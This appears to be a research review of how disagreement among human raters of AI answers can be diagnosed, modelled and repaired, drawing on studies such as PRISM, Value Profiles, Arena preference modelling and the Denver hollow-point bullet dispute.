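After six conversations, the stated preference changes the estimate much more than the choices do. By the same arithmetic, a stated preference that correlates at 0.5 with the true weights is as informative as the choices from about 22 conversations. At a correlation of 0.3 it is as informative as about six conversations, and at 0.7 about 63. Asking one question takes far less work than collecting that many choices, so asking new raters for their preferences would be useful even if they had only moderate self-insight.

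If stated weights carry no information, B should be near zero, and the estimate then shrinks towards the average rater. But the analyst has to estimate B from noisy data. PRISM participants rated the importance of eight attributes, so with 12 text cues a full B would have 96 entries, and errors in those entries can outweigh any gain from using the stated weights.

### What a fair test requires

To show that reasons help, a researcher has to predict judgments that were not used to train the model or write the profile. The researcher should compare those predictions with those of a strong pooled model trained on the same data, because personal information may only make up for a weak baseline. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, improving the pooled model helped more than eight times as much as adding the best personal information. A second comparison, with a model given the rater's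 earlier choices but not the reasons, would show whether the reasons improve predictions beyond what the choices alone can do.

Even a perfect model of individual raters may improve little on a pooled model. Consider again a pair on which 70% of labels favour answer A, so a pooled model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time. If 81% of raters choose A 82% of the time and the other 19% choose it 20% of the time, a model that knows each rater's habits would be right about 82% of the time. But if 40% of raters always choose A and the rest pick at random, that model would still be right only 70% of the time, because it can't predict random picks. Persistent disagreement is about the same in both cases.

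In the second case, the rater model improves in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. It can predict A with certainty for the raters who always choose it and make less certain predictions for the others, so its average log loss, the penalty used in reward-model training, falls from 0.61 to 0.42. Researchers should therefore report log loss as well as accuracy.

Pooled models can also learn to predict how raters will split, without any information about individual raters. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to estimate the share of a population that would prefer one answer. One of the models agreed with the majority 87% of the time after training on 50,000 pairs with one label each, and 83% of the time after training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. The two runs used different training methods, and the labels came from an AI model that played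 random personas, so the figures may not carry over to people. Predicting a split also doesn't show that a model can predict which raters will be on each side.

### Profiles inferred from labels

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of text profiles. The researchers gave an AI model some of a person's ratings and asked it to list the values or beliefs behind them, adding that "It is okay to be speculative". A second model read the list and predicted the person's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half the raters and tested it on the other half. They also trained versions that replaced the list with the rater's demographics, with the earlier ratings themselves, or with no information about the rater.

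The table shows the percentage of ratings predicted correctly in three of the larger datasets. The profiles are those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Task | No information | Demographics | Inferred profile | Earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on public issues in the US | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |

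The profiles improved accuracy by about four to eight points over a trained pooled model. Using the earlier ratings themselves improved it more, as expected, since the profiles are summaries of those ratings. By the researchers' measure, the profiles kept at least 70% of the useful information. In a fourth dataset the gain was 18 points, but its "raters" were separate values, rights and duties, not people.

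A profile's quality depends on the model that writes it. On the toxicity task, profiles by two smaller models did not help, and one model's profiles lowered accuracy by about two points. The model that reads the profile seems to use it sensibly. When the researchers showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions, it correctly matched each profile to its predictions in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset.

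Even when the profiles predict well, they are not evidence of self-insight. A person who is completely wrong about their own priorities can still have an accurate profile, because the AI model's profile is based on what they did, not what they would say. Similarly, the paid observers in the experiments by Morris and colleagues worked out people's weights by watching their choices. A rater's own description would demonstrate private knowledge only if it contained something that such an observer misses.

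A profile that predicts someone's ratings accurately may also give the wrong reason for them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several values could explain the same ratings and that the profile is a guess among them. In a small dataset where British participants had explained their opinions in writing, profiles did not significantly improve predictions of those explanations. The researchers suggest letting people edit their profiles, but did not test whether people found them accurate.

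### Descriptions and reasons written by raters

Sorensen and colleagues also used PRISM, the only dataset in their study where they compared raters' own descriptions of what they want from an AI with inferred profiles. The model had to tell a participant's favourite answer from the runner-up. It was right 56.6% of the time without information about the participant, 58.4% with the participant's importance ratings, 59.6% with the participant's written description of how an AI should behave, and 60.4% with an inferred profile.

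Other results from the same test suggest that much of these gains may be noise. Telling the model whether the participant had a job produced 59.6%, the same as the written description. Giving it up to eight of the participant's earlier choices produced only 58.0%, less than the profile that summarised those choices. The dataset had about 8,000 choices, and most of the figures have margins of error of one to two points. Sorensen and colleagues put more weight on their larger datasets.

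Reasons written for individual judgments seem to help far more in *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026). Four annotators had judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each label in a sentence averaging 14 words. The researchers combined a model that predicted each annotator's labels with one that generated the annotator's explanations. This raised the F1 score, which combines the rates of false and missed labels, from 70.5 to 93.9.

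The explanations probably did not cause this jump. Sarumi and colleagues report that they froze the label-predicting model while the other model learned to explain, so the explanations had no obvious way to improve the label predictions. The 70.5 comes from an earlier paper, and they did not train an otherwise identical version without explanations. The test set contained only 50 items, and all four annotators had also supplied the training data. A convincing test would be to train the same model twice, once with the real explanations and once with explanations shuffled between annotators.

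*PRISM-X* tested personalisation on the people themselves. Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each participant talked with four unlabelled models at once, in conversations on four kinds of topic, and then ranked and rated them. All but some of the prompted versions used the same small open model, Llama 3.1 8B:

- The generic model had no further training.
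- The pooled model learned from all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The individually tuned model learned from the same choices but also had a vector for each participant.
- The prompted model received a text description of the participant, and for some participants it was a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

Some descriptions contained only demographics. Others added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's description of a good AI, old conversations and ratings. The experiment with the prompted model therefore tested a mixture of stated and inferred preferences.

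| Model | First answer chosen as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

The pooled model achieved about three quarters of the individually tuned model's gain in ratings. The remaining gap of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first was not. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like. This supports the same conclusion about baselines, although the experiment measured how much people liked new answers, not how well a model predicted their labels.

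The poor result for descriptions is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the prompted models wrote shorter first answers and participants favoured longer ones. Their first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned ones. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be a participant's favourite. Richer descriptions also received higher average ratings than demographics alone (59 versus 52). Kirk and colleagues caution that stronger models would probably make better use of such prompts.

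In a separate test, GPT-4o read a participant's demographics, description of values and wishes for an AI, then predicted how that person would rank the four conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Some of GPT-4o's accuracy may come from general tastes that people and simulated users shared, such as liking longer and more specific answers. The test didn't include a simulator with no description, or with somebody else's, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed.

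The self-descriptions in PRISM may also be poorly suited to this purpose. *Drift* (2025), which personalises models from users' choices, warns that they are not guaranteed to match the preferences behind the ratings. It used PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark, both for this reason and because no participant supplied more than 50 examples.

### Criteria learned from choices alone

A developer who only wants to find out what raters reward may not need to ask them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looks for interpretable criteria in the preference data itself. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Analysts name each feature by summarising the texts that activate it most, and can then build a readable reward function from the features (*Interpretability Is Not Just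 a Tax*, 2026).

Learning features with an autoencoder can reveal preferences that nobody thought to put in a survey. Kirk and colleagues cite a finding from this method that Reddit users prefer informal answers while PRISM participants dislike them. A model that pooled the two datasets would average these opposite tastes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* objects that the autoencoder learns its features separately from the preferences, so the features may not be the ones that matter to raters. The weights are also usually the same for every prompt, although people may want different things from a poem and a tax calculation.

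*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) expresses the criteria as written principles. An AI model reads pairs of answers with the recorded choices and proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those against the data and discards the ones that fail. The remaining principles form a short "constitution", which is judged by how many of the original choices an AI rater can reproduce by following it.

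A constitution for a single rater would look much like a list of stated reasons. But if a rater's favourite answers are usually both longer and more thorough, "choose the more thorough answer" and "choose the longer answer" would reproduce nearly the same choices. Those choices would give the method little basis for picking between the two principles, though the rater might know which is right. A rater's own reason could probably add most in such cases, and a developer could test it with new pairs in which the longer answer is less thorough.

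In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) modelled preferences as weights on named attributes. They fitted a choice model to about 115,000 comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The inputs were 13 features of each answer, an AI judge's accuracy score and which model wrote it. They estimated the average weight on each feature and how widely the weights vary between users, rather than each user's weights. The table gives these values for an answer that is one standard deviation longer, or that contains a table, emoji or link.

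| Feature | Average weight | Spread between users | Users whose taste runs against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |

A pooled model would correctly learn that most people like longer answers, but its near-zero weight on emoji would hide the fact that some users strongly like them and others strongly dislike them. The 9% who prefer shorter answers is close to the share implied by the PRISM estimates, although both figures assume that the weights follow a normal distribution. An estimated 16% of users gave no weight to the accuracy score, but some of this may be due to the AI judge's mistakes.

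The researchers then simulated users with these tastes and calculated how often each would prefer the best of ten models' answers to the one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their set. Answers picked for the average user won 54% of the time, and answers picked for each user's tastes won 65%. Answers picked by a system that started from the average user and learned from 40 simulated choices won 60%.

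These gains assume that each user's tastes stay the same across prompts, which the data cannot establish. Fradkin and colleagues treat every comparison as independent, so someone who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow adds as much to the estimated spread of tastes as two people with fixed, opposite tastes. If tastes on Arena vary within people as much as the weight on length did in PRISM, the real benefit of knowing the user is smaller than in the simulation.

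The researchers also turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers. Judged by that user's tastes, Gemini's answers with these instructions beat its ordinary answers 68% of the time, but only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes. So words seem precise enough to convey a person's tastes to a capable model. But the researchers derived the instructions from known weights, and the estimated preference model scored the answers, so the result doesn't show that people could write such instructions for themselves.

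### Why the results differ

Rater models predict better when they have a longer history of the rater's choices. On the hate-speech task, Sorensen and colleagues reached 71.6% accuracy with one earlier rating, 75.5% with eight and 76.3% with up to 32. In the Arena simulation, ten choices gave 29% of the possible gain from knowing the user, and 40 gave 58%. Stated reasons should help most when histories are short, as in PRISM, but a small dataset also makes it hard for a model to learn how to use the reasons.

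How much a rater's profile improves prediction also depends on the kind of disagreement. On the toxicity task, sorting raters into two groups, roughly those more and less tolerant of offensive language, raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.6%, almost as much as giving each rater their own profile. This one stable difference seems to explain much of the disagreement on that task. Preferences between chatbot answers depend more on the prompt, so a single description of the rater helps less.

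Raters' descriptions of themselves can be very informative when they are closely related to the question. In the opinion survey, knowing only a person's self-described political ideology raised accuracy from 52.0% to 59.2%. General importance ratings are much less closely related to a particular choice between two answers, so a developer would probably learn more by asking whether someone likes tables or long answers than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

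Raters may also be more willing to answer such questions than to have an AI model profile them. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. Greater willingness would be a good reason to use written profiles even if they predicted no better than inferred ones.

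To test whether raters' reasons improve predictions, researchers could collect a few dozen choices from each rater and then ask for a short description of what the rater rewards. An AI model would write a competing description from the same choices. Researchers would give the same prediction model these choices with each description in turn, and compare how well it predicted the rater's later choices. Swapping descriptions between raters would show how much of any gain comes from preferences that nearly all raters share.

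## Which repairs follow from the cause of a disagreement, and do they work?

A clearer definition may settle a disagreement between two raters if the cause is a vague criterion. But if they disagree about values, clarifying the definition turns one side's view into the official instruction, which removes the conflict from the data without resolving it. Each of the other repairs can also go wrong when a developer misjudges the cause.

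| Suspected cause | Repair | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters read a criterion differently | Rewrite it or split it into narrower ones | The new wording imposes one side's values |
| Raters see the answers differently because some lack facts | Supply the facts, such as a checked calculation | Raters still disagree, and the checking was wasted |
| Raters are inconsistent | Repeat the question or average more judgments | The average outvotes a minority with a stable view |
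| Raters have no preference | Allow ties | Raters skip hard comparisons, and slight preferences go unrecorded |
| Raters want different things | Keep their views separate | The model learns some raters' mistakes as if they were tastes |

### Choosing a repair for each item

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested two repairs on ratings of how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. In the first round, they measured how unsure individual raters were about each item, which they call ambiguity, and separately how much raters disagreed with one another. They then added context to the ambiguous items. For a comment, this might be the post it replied to, which can reverse a judgment of toxicity. They gave items with high disagreement to a new group, who rated them, discussed their differences and wrote new guidelines.

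Context reduced ambiguity among the most ambiguous tenth of items, by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement among the tenth with the most disagreement, by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively. Some of the reduction may be regression to the mean, since items chosen for extreme scores in one round tend to score less extremely in the next.

A wrong diagnosis also increased disagreement in the experiment. When every item got extra context, disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, likely because unsure raters stay near the middle of the scale and move apart according to their own standards once context makes them sure. In a simulation, choosing a repair for each item lowered both ambiguity and disagreement, while using the same repair for every item lowered one and raised the other. But when Chen and Zhang included the items that needed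 no repair, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Targeting repairs therefore seems worthwhile for the worst items, but less so for a whole dataset.

The study's measure of disagreement does not distinguish disagreements caused by vague criteria from those caused by conflicting values, so both kinds of item went to discussion. That may be why guidelines helped less with toxicity, where people can understand an instruction and still object to it.

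### The Denver police bullets

The best-known attempt to separate facts from values in a public dispute began in 1974, when the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point, which was supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more effectively and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. A proposed law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. Both sides recruited ballistics experts.

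Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman intervened. They noticed that everyone was arguing for or against whole bullets. This mixed up what a bullet ought to do, which is a question of policy, with what each bullet actually does, which is a question of ballistics. Policymakers were acting as amateur ballistics experts, and the experts as amateur policymakers. Hammond and Adelman split the work into four steps:

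1. They found out from policymakers which effects mattered. There were three: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each effect.
3. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the effects, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
4. They combined the weights with the experts' ratings to give each bullet a score.

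The ratings showed that a bullet could have more stopping power without causing more injury. Stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depended on how far the bullet penetrated. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

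This can end a dispute without changing anyone's values, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the police give stopping power a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and their opponents do the reverse.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Safety | Police score | Opponents' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First proposal | 7 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| New option | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

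When the only choices are the standard bullet and the first proposal, the police want the first proposal and their opponents want to keep the standard bullet. Both sides prefer the new option. But if the police gave stopping power a weight of 0.9, they would score the first proposal at 6.5 and the new option at 6.0, and the dispute would return.

The equal weights in effect favored safety over stopping power. Dawes reports that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, so giving each of the three effects a third of the weight gave safety about two thirds and stopping power one third. A developer who gave equal weights to helpfulness, correctness and brevity would make the same mistake, because raters' scores for helpfulness and correctness are nearly identical in HelpSteer2.

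Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight. This supports ruling out the other bullets, but not the final choice. Among the eight, more stopping power always came with more harm, so the choice among them depended on the weights.

Some philosophers of science also doubt that experts can supply facts free of values. Someone had to decide how bad an injury must be to count as serious, and that decision affects every rating on the scale. The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal project of the same period, commissioned army researchers to model how well handgun bullets incapacitate people. A ranking on that measure would not settle how much injury a city should accept in return for more effective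 bullets.

Denver is also a single case, and the evidence that the method worked is that the parties accepted the result. Hammond, Klitz and Cook (1977), in *How Systems Analysts Can Provide More Effective Assistance to the Policy Maker*, conceded that such decision aids had few success stories. They demonstrated a similar method on American energy policy, but with three invented policymakers, so this could not show whether real ones would accept the outcome. A later paper, *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, still argued that failing to separate fact from value wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary disputes.

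A developer could follow the same steps with AI answers by having specialists mark factual errors and ordinary users decide how much an error matters compared with, say, an unfriendly tone. A study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes cites, supports collecting the parts of a judgment separately. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

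The analogy is weaker for the combining step. Survival time shows which combination of features is best, but most AI answers have no such outcome. The way a rater weighs warmth against brevity may also be the preference the developer wants to learn. An expert cannot settle how warm an answer is, either. The Denver method suits disagreements in which raters would change their scores if they learned a checkable fact.

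### Does discussion improve judgment or only agreement?

Discussion can reveal why raters disagree. For example, they may find that one of them missed an error or read the prompt differently. Chen and Zhang review crowdsourcing studies in which workers resolved disagreements through simple reflection or live argument. They also cite a finding that discussion can fail when the context is ambiguous or missing. If neither rater knows what a comment was replying to, for instance, they can't settle its meaning by discussing it.

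Discussion can raise agreement without improving raters' judgment. Suppose 40 of 100 raters notice a subtle error in an answer, and after discussion 90 of the 100 give the same verdict. The 40 may have shown the error to most of the others, or the others may have talked most of the 40 out of a correct judgment. The agreement rate is the same either way, so when an answer has a known error, a developer should count how many raters moved from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

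Matters of taste have no correct verdict to count, but a developer can still look for signs of pressure by checking whether people keep their new view in private, as McCarthy's participants mostly did. Those participants also overestimated how much they agreed, so raters' belief that they have reached a consensus is poor evidence that they have.

Another test is to show one group of raters only how the others voted, and a second group both the votes and the reasons. If the second group changes its choices more often, the reasons had an effect beyond telling raters they were in the minority, though a persuasive reason can still be wrong.

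In *Judgment Sieve*, the benefit of discussion came through written guidelines. Guidelines put less social pressure on raters than live discussion does, since a rater can read them without facing the people who wrote them. But a guideline may preserve the view of whoever argued best, and everyone who follows it will then appear to agree.

Whatever the format, developers should keep the judgments raters made before the discussion. Once five people have talked a case through, their judgments are no longer independent, and their original disagreement can't be recovered from the final labels.

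### Repeating, averaging or replacing inconsistent judgments

If a rater gives their usual answer 80% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority raises this to about 90%, as long as the rater doesn't remember their earlier answers. Asking three different people works just as well if each of them also gives that answer 80% of the time.

Adding raters works badly when they disagree because their preferences consistently differ, not because of noise. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. With five raters per pair, the majority picks A 68% of the time, and with 101 raters, about 98% of the time. A developer who thought the split was noise would see the larger sample as a success, but 40% of people would still prefer B, and the majority labels would almost never show it.

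A third option is to fit a model to a person's judgments and use its predictions in place of the judgments, which is called bootstrapping. The model applies the same weights every time, so it removes the person's inconsistency. Dawes collected studies that compared judges with models of themselves, and with models whose weights had a sensible sign but were otherwise random. The table gives average correlations with the actual outcome for four of these studies.

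| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The models beat the people they imitated on all four tasks. But random weights did about as well or better, so most of the gain came from applying any sensible rule consistently, and little from the judges' particular weights. This is fine for predicting grades, but it would defeat the purpose of preference data, because random weights would be perfectly consistent without representing anyone's preferences.

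Bootstrapping is also riskier when the model leaves out cues the judge noticed. Karelaia and Hogarth found that bootstrapping's advantage was smaller when people had to work out the cues for themselves, as raters of AI answers do. In PRISM, the measured text cues left most of the variation in ratings unexplained, and a model that replaced the raters would discard that variation, whether or not it was noise. Asking the raters again is slower but safer. Filtering out inconsistent raters is cheaper than either, but it can remove a point of view along with the noise.

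### Showing raters their own weights

Another possible repair is to show raters how much weight their judgments gave each cue, which psychologists call cognitive feedback. Task information instead tells people how the cues actually relate to the outcome. Karelaia and Hogarth cite a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor as finding that people learn more from task information than from cognitive feedback.

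Karelaia and Hogarth's own meta-analysis supports the same conclusion. It includes 163 learning tasks with results from before and after practice, which averaged 103 trials. They multiplied the match between a person's weights and the best weights (G in the lens model equation) by the person's consistency (R). This product rose by 0.20 on average. After adjusting for people's starting levels and differences between tasks, it rose more when people had task information, but neither outcome feedback nor cognitive feedback had a detectable benefit.

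The advantage of task information was limited. Without adjustment, the product rose by 0.35 with task information and by 0.28 with no feedback, and the groups started from different levels. Karelaia and Hogarth also do not list task information among the factors that improve the accuracy of the judgments themselves.

In preference data, the closest equivalent to task information is a statement of what the developer wants raters to reward. If a developer wants factual errors to outweigh any difference in style, telling raters so will probably work better than telling them they have been giving style a weight of 0.6.

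When a developer wants to learn raters' own preferences, there are no correct weights to teach, so the meta-analysis is little help in judging whether feedback is useful. The developer could instead use feedback to check whether raters' stated reasons match their choices. Suppose a rater claims to value concision but usually picks the longer answer. If shown a few of those choices, the rater might explain that the shorter answers had left something out, or might realise that they like detail more than they thought.

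Asking raters to explain their captured weights only makes sense when the weights are reliable. Weights estimated from a few conversations are mostly noise, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people would accept a false description of their choices and justify it. A developer should first confirm the weights on a second set of judgments, and should ask raters whether the description is right before asking them to explain it.

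### Training on reasons as well as choices

A model can also train directly on raters' reasons. If one rater chooses answer A because it is more accurate and another chooses answer B because it is shorter, their labels conflict but their reasons are compatible. A model trained on both reasons could learn that A is more accurate and that B is shorter.

A simple way to do this is to add a second term to the usual penalty:

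penalty = −log P(A over B) − γ log P(reason | prompt, both answers, A preferred)

The first term is the usual one for the choice. The second is large when the model assigns the written reason a low probability, so training also makes the model more likely to produce that reason, and γ sets the second term's weight. The same addition works with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

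Reasons could make training more efficient by showing which quality the rater preferred when, say, the chosen answer is both longer and more accurate. Consistent with this, *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) reports that adding reasons to existing preference datasets let models learn from less data and perform better sooner. The models were also less biased towards long answers and hallucinated less.

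However, an AI model wrote those reasons after raters had made their choices. The observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments were in the same position, and they explained other people's judgments with plausible theories. If a rater picked an answer because it was long, the AI model may well attribute the choice to the answer's accuracy. The trained model could then become less biased towards length because the invented reason replaced the rater's motive with a better one. A developer may welcome that, but it corrects the raters without explaining their choices.

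Machine-written reasons are especially unhelpful for diagnosing disagreement, because an AI model can argue equally fluently for A or B whether the raters split over values, misread the prompt or clicked at random. Only the raters could say why they chose as they did, and there is little evidence that their reasons improve training. Sarumi and colleagues used the annotators' own explanations and report a large gain, but the gain probably had another cause.

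The most informative comparison would use pairs on which raters disagree. A developer would train one model on the raters' own reasons and another on reasons that an AI model wrote for the same choices. If the first model predicted new disagreements no better than the second, the developer could save the money it spends asking raters for reasons.

### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who must pick one winner can't report that they would have been happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might matter. They asked Malaysian participants to judge three AI answers to each prompt separately as acceptable or not, and to give a short reason. The 107 prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each prompt, and the final sample had 20 participants.

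On 79% of prompts, at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority. Training on a single winner would treat the other acceptable answers as losers. For example, all three participants accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. Two of them also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it gave realistic options.

Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign that rival cultural or practical viewpoints each have majority support. A simple calculation gives a less interesting explanation. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted every answer with that probability, whatever it said, the chance of at least two out of three accepting a given answer would be

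3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ = 0.72

With 0.72 in place of 0.65, the same formula gives an 81% chance that at least two of the three answers reach a majority, close to the 79% that the researchers observed. The observed figure therefore shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that most prompts have competing cultural interpretations, though the written reasons suggest that some do.

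The study also reports that picking one winner distorts which answers look popular. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But two or more answers tied for first on 44 prompts, and the researchers describe the rule for breaking ties only as "arbitrary or implementation-specific". A rule that gave ties to the earliest letter could account for most of A's lead. If all three answers were equally acceptable, A would win about 56 prompts under that rule, B 31 and C 19.

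Even so, the basic complaint about forced choices holds. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer, which a single-winner label would have hidden. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so the harm to one is unknown. They also did not ask which acceptable answer people liked best, and a person can accept two answers while strongly preferring one.

Developers could ask raters both whether each answer is acceptable and which one they prefer. The yes-or-no judgments can train a model to predict how likely people are to accept each answer, so an answer that two out of three people accept keeps a fairly high score even when another answer scores higher. Choices between the acceptable answers can then show which one people prefer. If developers asked only about acceptability, training would do little to improve answers that were already good enough.

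### Keeping separate views

Some disagreements remain after raters have the facts, understand the criteria and can mark ties. Majority voting then favours whichever group supplied more raters. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with the most relevant experience may be rare on crowdwork platforms. Older adults can hold different views on ageing from crowdworkers, who are mostly younger, and a majority vote on an answer about ageing would usually exclude the older adults' views. The paper instead trains one model to predict each rater's labels as a separate task, so the model's predictions preserve the disagreement.

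A model that keeps raters' differing views apart also preserves their mistakes. If one group of raters regularly misses errors in statistics, the model will learn that they "prefer" the faulty answers, and a chatbot personalised for similar users might give them more of these answers. Before keeping two views apart, a developer should check whether either side's reasons depend on a false claim. If a rater writes "The second answer gets the dosage right", the developer should look up the dosage and then ask both raters again. But if one rater says that an answer is too blunt and the other says that they like its bluntness, they have noticed the same thing, and there is nothing to correct.
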